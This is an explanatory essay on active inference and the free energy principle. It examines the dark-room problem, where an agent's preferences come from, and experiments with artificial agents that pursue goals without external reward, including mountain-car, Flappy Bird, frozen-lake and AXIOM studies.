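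The original claim sounds more convincing for body temperature, where the forecast and the standard normally agree. A healthy person's temperature will be near 37 °C tomorrow, and their body works to keep it there. An animal well adapted to its environment usually gets what it needs, so we can often describe its needs as expectations without error. The description fails when an agent wants something unlikely, as people often do.

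Several parts of the claim survive, though not the promise of explaining purpose with forecasts alone. A predicted sensation may still set off a reflex at the last stage of a movement, even if the brain chose the movement by comparing a forecast with a preference. Writing preferences as probabilities is also useful because it puts them in the same units as information, so the agent can trade one against the other. The free energy principle itself survives on its "as if" reading, which, as Junker and colleagues note, leaves theorists free to include desires in their account of the mechanism.

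### Does such an agent deceive itself?

An agent that acts to confirm its own expectations seems likely to end up believing what suits it. An agent with only stubborn predictions can hardly avoid this. A hungry animal in a barren place would have to keep predicting food to keep looking for it. Junker and colleagues cite the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who calls such predictions "systematic misrepresentations of the environment". An agent with a separate *C* doesn't need to be wrong to act. It can believe there is probably no food nearby and still search because it prefers to eat.

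An agent that favours actions with low *G* can still avoid finding things out. Suppose the chess player thinks she is equally likely to be a strong player or an average one. Against a beginner, she would win with probability 0.99 if she is strong and 0.95 if she is average. Against a good opponent, she would win with probability 0.5 if she is strong and 0.1 if she is average. Playing the good opponent would give her 0.10 nats of information about her strength, compared with 0.01 from playing the beginner, but she would probably lose. With the same *C* as before, *G* is 1.54 for the good opponent and 0.16 for the beginner, so she favours the beginner by about 4 to 1.

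If she updates by Bayes' rule and allows for how weak the beginners are, beating them won't make her conceited. Ten wins would raise the probability she gives to being strong from 0.5 to only 0.60. An agent that follows Bayes' rule can't expect to move its beliefs in a particular direction by choosing what to look at, because the average of the beliefs it might end up with equals the belief it has now. Her choice of opponents keeps her ignorant without giving her a false belief. To deceive herself, she would also have to make a mistake in updating, such as forgetting that she had picked opponents she could beat.

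Proponents of self-evidencing reply that the world corrects unrealistic expectations. If there is no coffee in the house, an agent won't taste any, however firmly it expects to, and the error will persist until the agent changes something. They add a version of the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. According to that argument, a theory's predictive success would be a miracle if the theory had nothing right about the world. Likewise, an agent that keeps getting coffee by acting on its beliefs about cupboards and kettles must have some of those beliefs roughly right.

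This is a good answer to the suggestion that the agent might be wrong about everything. It is less reassuring about particular beliefs, because the agent discovers errors only in the beliefs it tests. Someone who thinks that water temperature makes no difference to the taste of coffee, and always uses boiling water, may never find out they are wrong, because the coffee is always drinkable. The chess player can go on beating beginners for years. An agent can also discover an error too late for the correction to be useful, as when a swimmer finds that they can't swim as far as they thought.

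Hohwy acknowledges in his book that self-evidencing can look viciously circular. He argues that it leads to accurate representation but also has a self-serving side, so the agent is neither always right nor always wrong. That seems right, but it describes a great many agents, whose accuracy will depend on what they prefer to observe, how much they value information and how easily they can avoid bad news.

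Self-deception becomes easier to produce if preferences apply to beliefs as well as observations. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) proposes a model of this kind, in which the agent weighs how much it likes a belief against a penalty for moving away from its prior belief. Suppose the player gets no new evidence and her prior probability of winning is 0.1. Certainty that she will win has a utility of 1, certainty that she will lose has a utility of 0, and the penalty is the KL divergence from her prior. The best balance is then a belief of 0.23. If certainty of winning has a utility of 2, the belief rises to 0.45. This is a plausible sketch of wishful thinking, but it relies on an addition to standard active inference. It also undoes the answer to the critics, since what she wants now directly changes what she believes.

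### Optimism

Optimism bias is a tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. In a common test, people estimate a risk, learn the actual rate and then estimate the risk again. Optimistic people revise their estimates more when the actual rate is lower than they guessed. Some proponents of self-evidencing think this bias follows naturally from the theory. On their account, an agent that overestimates its chances tries more things and misses fewer opportunities, so it gets more of the outcomes it prefers.

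A preferred distribution doesn't produce this bias by itself. The chess player gives winning 0.9 in *C* and forecasts it correctly at 0.1 or 0.2, so she is ambitious without being optimistic in the psychologists' sense. The bias requires something more, such as learning more from good news than from bad. (An agent could also become overconfident through optimistic inference, the planning error in which it supposes that it will succeed and works backwards, but that comes from the planning method and a designer can correct it.)

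The argument about missed opportunities doesn't show that an agent needs the bias either. Suppose a tournament costs 1 to enter and has a prize worth 10. If a player's chance of winning is 0.15, entering gains 0.5 on average, and a player with accurate beliefs will enter. A pessimist who puts the chance at 0.05 won't. But if the chance really is 0.05, entering loses 0.5 on average, and an optimist who thinks it is 0.15 will still enter. The accurate player makes the better choice in both cases. If a missed opportunity is worse than a failed attempt, the agent's preferences can reflect that without any false belief.

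Optimism helps when the belief itself changes the outcome, for instance if confidence makes the player concentrate better. It might also compensate for some other fault, such as giving up too soon. Both benefits depend on the circumstances. Persistence helps when the agent can solve the problem, but an optimist facing an unsolvable one will only wear themselves out.

Hohwy finds a more general optimism in self-evidencing, which he describes as modest: the belief that the world allows the agent to exist. An agent could hold this belief and still be pessimistic about its health or its marriage. Many people with depression are pessimistic about most things, even though the world allows them to exist. So even if every agent has this general optimism, it can't explain why some people overestimate their chances and others don't.

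## Where do the expectations come from, and why do they not lead to a dark room?

Critics of the free energy principle ask how it can explain why most animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, a question known as the dark-room problem. An agent whose only aim was to keep its surprisal low could do this, because each moment in the room would be like the one before and the agent could predict all of it. Yet people find long stretches in such a room unbearable.

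Proponents usually answer that creatures like us don't expect to be in dark rooms. If so, our expectations explain why we leave, and we need to know where those expectations come from.

### Predictable sensations and expected ones

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) debates the problem as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Thornton poses a dilemma. An agent with no real model, which goes only by how often each sensation occurs, would do best to shut out all sensation. But if an agent may have any model, we can always credit it with one that makes its behaviour unsurprising, and then the claim that it minimises surprisal is true by definition.

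Friston replies that the problem confuses the entropy of an agent's sensations, which measures how varied they are, with their average surprisal under the agent's model. The two are related as follows:

average surprisal = entropy of sensations + KL[actual frequencies ‖ model]

Suppose an agent's model gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1, and outdoors the agent sees light 90% of the time. The model fits, so the KL term is zero and the average surprisal equals the entropy, 0.325. In a dark room the entropy is zero, but every observation has a surprisal of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The agent therefore lowers its average surprisal by leaving, even though the room is completely predictable.

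Friston accepts that a creature with a different model would stay in the dark room. Some animals have evolved to live in caves, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat, unlike a human, might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

This answers the original problem if the agent's model stays fixed, but an agent that learns can still end up staying in the dark room. Suppose the 0.9 and 0.1 come from 90 observations of light and 10 of dark, and the agent adds one to the relevant count each time it looks. Someone then locks it in the dark room. After 80 looks, both counts are 90, so staying and leaving have the same expected surprisal. After one more look, staying has less. If the door then opens, the agent stays, even if it remembers that it is usually light outside.

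In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) studied the problem with a simulated agent. They propose that the paradox is mainly due to a long-standing belief that agents should encode accurate models of the world. This explanation fits the prisoner, which stays because it has learned its surroundings so accurately. An agent that kept expecting light would leave at the first opportunity.

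But allowing inaccurate expectations doesn't explain which ones an agent should have. If an agent gets enough food half the time, stubbornly expecting to starve is no more accurate than stubbornly expecting to eat. A separate preferred distribution, *C*, would get the prisoner out without requiring inaccurate expectations, unless *C* also came to match what the agent had seen.

### The work that the priors do

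Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprisal. Each sees a blob of pink pixels in the corner of its image. The first robot models how light falls on solid objects, so pink is unusual. It moves around to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth, which has roughly a human's understanding of football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

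The robots have the same aim and the same input, so any differences in their behaviour come from their models. Clark answers that the choice of model isn't arbitrary if the robots have to compete, since only those with suitable models will survive. Friston goes further, holding that just one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, so the principle determines which inhabitant is best. Clark objects that many species share a woodland, each adapted in its own way, and asks what it could mean for one of them to be optimal.

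Friston says that one could rank the woodland's creatures by average surprisal, because this is the entropy of their sensory states over time. That brings back the quantity he had set aside. If every creature's model fits its own life, the KL term is zero for all of them, and the creature with the most monotonous sensations ranks best. Squirrels would rank better if they were cave animals with cave animals' expectations. Squirrels actually stay out of caves because they would starve there. Friston could reply that a starving squirrel gets into states that no squirrel's model expects, but we can only know this if we already know what squirrels need.

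### Hunger, optimism and drinking too much

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, direct the challenge at predictive processing, the family of theories according to which the mind's core aim is to reduce prediction error. On these theories, hunger alone doesn't explain why someone would leave the room, because hunger is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone quote Colin Klein's description of lying with his eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Predictive processing has to explain why hunger moves him to get up even when it produces no prediction error.

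Sun and Firestone accept that an agent would leave a dark room if it predicted that it doesn't linger in them, but they worry that we can explain anything this way. We could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. The linguist Noam Chomsky had pointed out that people talk to themselves and play music in private, with nobody there to reward them. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this is either false, because such activities aren't always rewarding, or so flexible that it explains nothing.

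In their published reply, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) say that agents have optimistic predictions. During a famine, an animal's body keeps predicting adequate glucose, and the resulting error drives the animal to look for food. They also cite placebo treatments, in which a confident expectation of pain relief changes responses as far down as the spinal cord. This is good evidence that expecting relief can help produce it, but it doesn't show that wanting relief consists in expecting it.

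Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by imagining a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. All predictions about glucose and temperature come true there, yet most people would still want to leave. We could explain this by adding optimistic predictions about friends and mountain hikes, but Sun and Firestone argue that this reintroduces desires. A prediction counts as optimistic only if the agent wants it to come true, so an ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day alone.

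They also ask about pessimistic predictions. Suppose a woman going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions were self-fulfilling, hers would make her drink more, and her friends, who expect the same, would encourage her.

This is a serious objection to the claim that predictions alone motivate us, but a *C* separate from the predictions resolves it, as it did for the chess player. Suppose someone predicts that she will drink too much with probability 0.7, or 0.3 if she takes less cash, while *C* assigns that outcome only 0.1. Taking less cash then cuts the risk from 1.03 to 0.15. A separate *C* also resolves Klein's hunger case, and the Homeostatic Room if *C* includes friends and hikes.

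The charge of triviality is harder to answer, because we can put anything into *C*. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that once we have specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error, which makes the theory testable. That is a fair standard, and a researcher could meet it by measuring someone's preferences in one setting and using them to predict what that person does in another. But the theory then takes the initial expectations as given, so something else has to explain them. As Van de Cruys and colleagues point out, belief–desire psychology also has to explain where desires come from, so neither account has an advantage here.

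Timing is a further difficulty. In *Predictive Processing*, an archived but unpublished letter, Klein (2020) notes that an animal facing a lion can't wait for an answer that comes in the long run. Correcting an error takes time, and there is a trade-off between the speed of correction and the amount of information in the error signal. If the signal shows only that something is wrong, the brain has to keep guessing, like a parent who offers a fussy toddler one food after another. If it specifies exactly what was wrong, it takes as much bandwidth as sending the original input. So an animal that left its dark room only when the error became large enough might leave too late. Scoring plans in advance by expected free energy would help, though the scoring would also take time.

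### Would curiosity get the agent out?

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes explaining why agents avoid a barren environment from explaining why they seek out new environments. An agent that expects a familiar, well-lit kitchen has a reason to leave a dark room but no reason to explore.

*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020), the other published reply to Sun and Firestone, explains both by the value of information. Leaving the room may raise prediction error for a while, but what the agent learns will help it reduce error later.

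An agent that minimises expected free energy would often leave, but better prediction isn't the reason. As long as it stays in an unchanging room, it can already predict its future observations perfectly. Learning about the street would improve its predictions only if it was going to go outside anyway. It leaves because the epistemic term makes it value information for its own sake. Seth and colleagues say that this term arises naturally from the mathematics and that nobody bolted it on. But Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who also signed this reply, had argued otherwise in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*

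The value of information is also limited. Suppose the agent thinks the door is equally likely to open onto a garden or a street. Looking is then worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If looking means a moment of light, and the agent's log preference for darkness over light is greater than 0.693, it keeps the door shut. If it does look, a second look at the same view gives it no new information. Curiosity can get an agent out of the room while there is something left to learn, but after that its other preferences determine whether it goes back.

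Sun and Firestone object that people reread poems they know well, and that a terminally ill patient may take the trip of a lifetime with little time left to benefit from better predictions. They also complain that "the long term" could mean a day or a lifetime. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail, but they regard the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses rather than a hypothesis. They offer testable models of particular behaviour, such as eye movements. Accurate predictions of eye movements would support those models, but they wouldn't show that the same principle explains why people read poetry.

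### Expecting things to change

Friston also argues in the dialogue that creatures that evolved in a changing world have models that predict change, including their own wandering from one state to another. An unchanging place would therefore not match their expectations, even if it were lit.

Suppose an agent's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each observation differing from the last. In a dark room, each observation after the first has a surprisal of 2.30 nats. In a room where a lamp switches on or off between observations, the surprisal is 0.105 nats. The agent therefore leaves the dark room, but it could stay in the one with the lamp. To make it go outdoors, we would have to specify what kind of change it expects.

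Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that agents have a more general expectation that their prediction error will keep falling. The lamp would satisfy this only while the agent was learning its rhythm. Afterwards the agent would need something new to learn, which sounds much more like boredom. But an agent that wants its errors to fall needs errors to reduce, so it can't simply be keeping them low. Expecting progress is an additional prior, and like the others it needs a source.

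Some theories drop expectations about particular outcomes and make variety the aim. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) compares two of them with active inference. One is based on empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. If an agent outdoors can reach any of four distinguishable places, its empowerment is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. In a dark room where every action leads to the same darkness, its empowerment is zero.

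The other theory, maximum occupancy, holds that agents try to follow as many different paths of actions and states as possible. On this theory, agents seek food and safety to stay alive and keep exploring, whereas the usual view is that they explore to find food and safety. Kiefer argues that such agents appear to pursue goals only because of a "survival instinct" implicit in how the theory divides the world into actions and states. If Kiefer is right, even an agent that wants only variety depends on a built-in condition about continuing to exist.

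### Evolution and the body's set points

Natural selection is the most plausible source of our basic preferences. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversion to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of innate priors. On this account, an animal that didn't mind dehydration would leave fewer descendants than one that drank. Friston extends the idea to the body, suggesting that the wavelengths an eye responds to reflect an assumption about the light in the animal's surroundings.

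Selection can also explain why these preferences don't change with experience. An animal that got used to dehydration and came to prefer it would soon die. So evolution keeps preferences fixed, at least for the few quantities that have to stay within narrow limits, unlike those of the prisoner in the dark room.

But selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which isn't always what keeps the animal alive. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die. We can say that their models include this expectation, but we know that only from how salmon reproduce. In the dialogue, Friston notes that some people equate fitness with low free energy. The salmon example suggests that fitness comes first and determines which expectations matter.

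An evolutionary origin is not evidence for expectations over rewards, because selection could equally have given animals a reward function that scores dehydration as bad. Kiefer describes preferred distributions as models of the body's set points and counts them as a form of intrinsic motivation, because they are built into the agent rather than learned. He adds that in practice they work much like a reward function that a designer writes for the purpose.

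Set points also don't cover most of what people want. Sun and Firestone's ascetic has much the same set points as anyone else, and a hunger striker acts against her set points.

### Learning from experience

If agents can also learn their preferences, as Sajid and colleagues say they can, people with the same biology could come to want different things, though this depends largely on how the learning works.

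Suppose an agent can go to either of two places, A or B. It starts with a count of one for each place and adds one to a place's count every time it goes there. Its preference for a place is that place's share of the total, so it begins at 0.5 for each. After eight visits to A and none to B, the counts are 9 and 1, and its preference for A is 0.9. This preference depends only on where the agent has been, so it would be the same even if all the food were at B.

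The agent doesn't need a reason to get into this position. If it always knows where it will end up and places no value on information, the risk of going to A is −ln *C*(A). A softmax over risk then makes it choose A with a probability of exactly *C*(A). The chance that its first eight visits are all to A is:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 8/9 = 1/9

The same is true of B, so two agents in nine will spend their first eight visits in one place by chance. An agent that has spent all eight at A has a surprisal of only 0.105 when it finds itself there again, compared with 2.30 at B. Its observations are excellent evidence for its model of itself as something that goes to A, even though it may be starving. By the same rule, an agent kept in a dark room would come to prefer darkness.

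We could avoid the trap by having the agent add three counts for a visit with a meal and none for a visit without one, so that it learns to prefer B. But those three counts are a score for how good a meal is, and the agent computes it internally, so its preferences would then come from a reward signal.

Preferences could also come directly from the agent's forecasts. Kiefer describes a version of expected free energy in which the preference model is the agent's predictive model averaged over its actions. If the chess player gave her two openings equal weight, her "preferred" probability of winning would be 0.15, halfway between her chances with each. That is a sensible forecast, but it doesn't describe what she wants.

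Van de Cruys and colleagues think that experience mostly changes an expectation's precision. Repeating an action makes it a habit, and failure can make a goal more like an ordinary belief. In their example, a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths finds out that she isn't and revises her view of herself. But another child with the same results would study harder. They say the difference depends on how confident the child is that she can reach the goal. But two children with the same confidence may differ in how much they care about maths, and a theory of preferences has to explain that difference too.

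### Learning from other people

We also adopt goals from our parents and peers. Van de Cruys and colleagues use this to explain hunger strikers and martyrs, whose social or ideological expectations temporarily get more precision than the signals from their bodies. Evolution alone can't explain these expectations, since nobody genetically inherits the rules of a religious fast. In the 2012 dialogue, Clark also emphasises that each generation grows up in surroundings that earlier generations built.

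Counting what other people do can't fully explain where expectations come from. A hunger striker has seen people eat when hungry thousands of times and has probably seen very few refuse. If she copied the most common behaviour, she would eat. She must give some people's example more weight than others', perhaps because she admires them or shares their cause. Her admiration also needs explaining, and it looks like a preference she already had. Social learning can explain how a goal spreads through a group, but not why anyone first had it.

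### Preferences from a designer

An artificial agent can get its preferences from the person who builds it. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Filippo Torresan, Ryota Kanai and Manuel Baltieri tested how much the details of those preferences matter. Their agents started in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid and had four moves to reach the opposite corner. The agents could see which square they were on but had to learn what their actions did. Of the 256 possible plans, six reached the goal.

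The researchers varied the preferred distribution in two ways. With a hard goal, nearly all the probability was on one square. With a soft goal, squares closer to the target had more probability than squares further away. Some agents had the same distribution throughout, while others had a different one for each step, which gave them intermediate goals along a route. Ten agents of each kind had 200 attempts of five steps.

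| Preferences | Reaching the goal | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten agents on every attempt from the 8th | Kept to one route |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, with some failures after the 17th attempt | Kept to one route |
| Soft, without intermediate goals | At least 60% of agents on most later attempts; at the goal 15% of the time | Found all six |
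| Hard, without intermediate goals | At least 60% of agents on most later attempts; at the goal 14.2% of the time | Found all six |

The last two percentages appear to be shares of time steps. An agent could be at the goal on only one step in five, so the maximum would be 20%, and the difference between 15% and 14.2% is small.

The perfect record of the agents with hard intermediate goals is less impressive given that their designers had told them which square to be on at every step. The agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes but learned more about how the grid worked. Torresan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route.

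The agents without intermediate goals also did badly for a while around the 50th attempt, partly because an agent can score a plan it knows nothing about as less risky than one it knows will work. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A plan that the agent knows will reach the goal on its fourth move spends three moves on the wrong squares, so its total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.90. For an untried plan, the agent may have no idea where it will be and give every square a probability of 1/9. The risk is then 1.91 per move, or 7.62 in total. With intermediate goals, the successful plan matches the preferences at every step, and its risk is 0.33.

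Torresan and colleagues call this an implicit epistemic drive, since it leads agents to try unfamiliar plans and see where they lead. It didn't ruin the agents' performance, partly because they took the action with the highest total probability across all the plans that recommended it, instead of following the single most probable plan.

They conclude that specifying a preferred distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". In larger applications, researchers commonly include the reward from a reinforcement learning environment among the agent's observations and mark high rewards as preferred. The experiment shows that a designer who replaces rewards with preferences still has to decide how concentrated to make those preferences and whether to guide the agent along the way. It can't show which approach works better, because it didn't include a reinforcement learning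 agent.

We can ask a machine's designer, who had purposes before building it, where its preferences came from. Torresan and colleagues left open how an agent might learn its preferences in different environments. An agent that learned them by counting would need some protection from the habit trap, and a designer who provided that protection would again be deciding what is good for the agent.

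## Can artificial agents act purposefully without a reward signal?

In an artificial agent, unlike an animal, we can look up every number that affects a decision, so we can check what researchers mean when they report that an agent works without reward. An agent that gets no score from its environment may still have one in its objective or compute one internally. Its goal must also come from somewhere, and in the 3 × 3 grid the designers supplied it by specifying which squares the agents should prefer.

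### A car that learned to expect the hilltop

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) tried to solve the mountain-car problem, a standard control exercise, without using reward. A car in a valley has to park at the top of the hill to its right. Its engine is too weak for the steepest part of the slope, so it has to back up the opposite hill first to gain momentum. A reinforcement learning agent would usually estimate the reward to expect from each combination of position and velocity, and steer towards combinations with higher expected reward.

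Friston and colleagues instead specified a distribution, centred on the hilltop, for where the car should end up. They added an artificial force to the simulated landscape and used an optimisation program to adjust the force until the car, with nobody driving, settled into that distribution. The resulting force first sent the car away from the goal and then up the hill.

In each of 16 training trials, a random push sent the car away from the hilltop and the artificial force brought it back. The agent did not control the car but learned to predict its movement. By the end, the parameters of its model roughly matched those of the artificial force. The researchers then removed the force, switched off learning and let the agent act. Its model still predicted the movements it had experienced in training, and its actions reduced the errors in those predictions. The car backed up the left-hand slope,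 drove to the top of the right-hand one and used a little power to stay there. An unexpected wind made almost no difference, because the agent's actions cancelled it.

This worked only when the agent's predictions had enough precision, or confidence. When Friston and colleagues lowered the precision, the car rocked back and forth until it had far more momentum than it needed. With even less precision, it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and eventually it stopped resisting gravity.

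The simulation shows that an agent can reach a goal without receiving a reward or learning a value for each state. But its training also taught it how to get there. The optimisation program had already found a force that made the car back away first, and the agent only had to learn to expect the same movement. The paper's claim to have solved a benchmark problem in "a handful of trials" leaves out that earlier search. The agent also started with the correct form of the equations for the car's motion and had to learn only their parameters.

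Friston and colleagues anticipate the objection that they did all the hard work themselves. They reply that the agent still doesn't need to optimise a policy, and that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". This is a fair description of the experiment, but it makes the result less useful as an account of purpose, because the agent's goal came from people who already had one.

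In later versions of the problem, the agent has to work out more of the solution itself. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, the agent receives a cost function and finds its goal almost immediately. In *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing*, it receives a desired goal state and plans 20 steps ahead. A car that drives right at full throttle never gets over the steep part, but this agent figures out that it should go left first. These simulations use different methods, so they don't replicate the 2009 result, but they show that an agent can find the route itself if its designers put the goal in its objective.

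### Rewarding an agent for familiar observations

Surprise-minimising reinforcement learning (SMiRL), developed by Berseth and colleagues, does without both the training environment and a specified goal. The agent learns what to expect from its own history. As Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, describe the method, the agent fits a probability distribution to its past observations and updates it at every step. It then looks for a policy that maximises:

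E[Σ γᵗ ln *p*(*o*ₜ|θₜ)]

Here θₜ are the parameters of the distribution the agent has fitted by time *t*, and γ discounts later steps. The agent includes θₜ in its description of the current state because the same observation can have a different score depending on the agent's history.

This is the formula for expected return, with the log probability of each observation in place of the reward. Suppose a robot on a rocking deck has been upright in 90% of its past observations. Being upright then scores ln 0.9, or −0.105, and lying down scores ln 0.1, or −2.303. The robot gets 2.2 more for each step it spends upright, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train it on these numbers. SMiRL therefore removes the reward that comes from the environment, but it gives the learner another one that the agent computes for itself. (Engineers have used a similar arrangement to train language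 models on their confidence in their own answers.)

The resulting behaviour depends heavily on the environment. If the deck keeps tipping the robot over, the robot has to learn to balance to keep its observations familiar. On a still floor, it could keep them familiar by doing nothing, like an agent in a dark room. If it spent most of its time lying down early on, it would learn to prefer lying down. Ovalle and Lucas note that in SMiRL's own environments, preferences built from the agent's first visual observations tended to go with good task performance. This result depends on those environments as much as on the method.

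Hugessen and colleagues (2024) developed a surprise-adaptive successor to agents that only avoid surprise. It can switch between avoiding surprise and seeking it, which gives it a reason to act in an unchanging environment. However, it still learns from a score that it computes internally.

### A bird that prefers to stay in the game

Ovalle and Lucas tested a related idea in Flappy Bird, a video game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The bird falls if it stops flapping, and the screen scrolls constantly, so it can't survive by hovering. The game normally gives a reward for each pair of pipes the bird passes, but Ovalle and Lucas withheld this reward. The agent received the positions of the bird and the pipes, and one other signal, *v*, which was 1 while the bird was in the game and 0 otherwise.

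The agent estimated θ, the proportion of its recent readings of *v* that were 1, and used this as its preferred probability of reading a 1. The surprisal was therefore −ln θ when the agent was in the game and −ln(1 − θ) when it was out of it.

Before the agent learned to play, it survived for about 19 to 62 steps. If a flight of 19 steps ends with a single reading of 0, θ is 0.95. Being in the game then has a surprisal of 0.05, and being out of it 3.00. After a flight of 62 steps, the figures are 0.016 and 4.14. So the agent started with a mild preference for staying in the game because it took most of its readings there. As it learned to fly better, it collected more 1s and the preference grew stronger, a process Ovalle and Lucas describe as circular self-evidencing.

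Two artificial agents acted to make their observations match their prior expectations. One was a standard reinforcement learner that minimised surprisal instead of maximising reward, and it trained for 1,000 episodes. The other minimised expected free energy, using several neural networks to predict the effects of its actions and an evolutionary search to generate plans. Both agents computed a score internally, but neither received the game's reward.

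Ovalle and Lucas correctly say that the signal *v* is neither positive nor negative in itself, but the agent learned to prefer 1 because of how the game recorded its crashes. Suppose the game had left the bird on the ground for 100 readings after each crash. A flight of 19 steps would then have produced 19 ones and 100 zeros, so θ would have been 0.16. Flying would have had a surprisal of 1.83 and lying on the ground 0.17, so the same agent would have learned to crash.

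Ovalle and Lucas expected that an agent would struggle to survive by making all its observations predictable, because the game changes too fast, so they had it track the one quantity that showed whether it was still playing. They compare this to an animal monitoring the state of its body, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what should count as the "body" of a simulated agent. Their experiment supports the claim that an agent can learn to survive without a task reward, but the designers had to know that survival mattered in order to choose the signal.

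### Frisbees and holes

Sajid and colleagues show what can happen when designers leave that out. Their agents moved around a frozen lake of nine squares, with a Frisbee on one of two squares and a hole on the other. Reaching either ended the episode, and an agent scored 100 if it found the Frisbee. The agents could observe whether the score was positive, neutral or negative.

In the main comparison, the researchers gave the active inference agent log preferences of 4 for a positive score and −4 for a negative one, so its preferred distribution made finding the Frisbee *e*⁸ (about 3,000) times as probable as falling in the hole. They ran each agent for 500 episodes and repeated this 200 times. The Frisbee and the hole stayed in place in one version and swapped places five times in the other.

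| Agent | Average score, fixed positions | Average score, changing positions |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Q-learning, constant exploration | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, decreasing exploration | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The large difference in the last column comes from the agents' models of the lake rather than from how they represented their goals. The active inference agent's model included both possible arrangements of the lake, so it inferred after one failure that the Frisbee had moved. The Bayesian agent's model had no such hidden arrangement, so it had to unlearn what it had learned in earlier episodes. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a reinforcement learner with explicit beliefs about the arrangement might do just as well. When they gave both agents equivalent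 goals in the unchanging lake, with a reward only for the Frisbee, the Bayesian agent scored 99.7 and the active inference agent 99.5.

The agent without preferences is more relevant to purpose without reward. It found the Frisbee only half the time, because visiting either square would reveal where both objects were. In another 15 simulations, an agent without preferences had to learn what it would observe on each square. It covered the lake without returning to squares it had already visited, and then tried new routes. Its behaviour was organised even though no term in its objective ranked one outcome above another. But Sajid and colleagues expect such an agent to stop behaving purposefully once it has learned a lake that doesn't change.

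Some agents that learned their preferences by counting kept finding the Frisbee and came to prefer it, while others kept falling in the hole and came to prefer that. In another set of ten simulations, the agents learned both the layout of the lake and their preferences. They explored at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole.

Sajid and colleagues count this as success because the agent has settled into a consistent way of behaving. By that standard, the hole-seekers are as good an example of self-evidencing as the Frisbee-seekers. They have a goal that nobody gave them, but an engineer who wanted an agent to seek the Frisbee would have to add a preference for it.

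### Reward as something to observe

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a more capable agent from VERSES. AXIOM learns to play simple video games from screen images. It starts with general assumptions about objects, such as that they move along paths made of simple segments and only occasionally affect one another. One part of its model divides the image into objects, and another assigns each object to a type. A third learns typical movements, such as falling or bouncing. A fourth learns when objects will switch from one movement to another and what reward will come with the switch. The model adds parts when its existing ones don't explain what is on the screen, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant parts.

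AXIOM treats reward as an observation. At each step the game provides an image and a reward, and the agent learns to predict both. For example, it can learn that a negative reward comes when a ball reaches the bottom of the screen. But when AXIOM plans, it scores each plan by expected utility plus expected information gain, and the utility depends only on reward. The formula gives this utility as the log probability of a reward. Taken literally, that would make a guaranteed penalty as good as a guaranteed point, so the designers also have to specify which rewards are better.

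The researchers compared AXIOM with two reinforcement learning systems. BBF learns which actions earn reward without modelling the game, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. Each system played each of ten games ten times, for 10,000 steps per run. The table shows the average total reward for each system and for a version of AXIOM without the information-gain term.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
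|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

*AXIOM* reports that its agent did better than BBF and DreamerV3, or about as well, in every game. The agent's average was the highest of the three in six games, with a very large lead in Gold and Hunt, and tied for highest in two, but it was the lowest in Cross and Drive. The agent has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It takes 18 milliseconds to update its model at each step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3.

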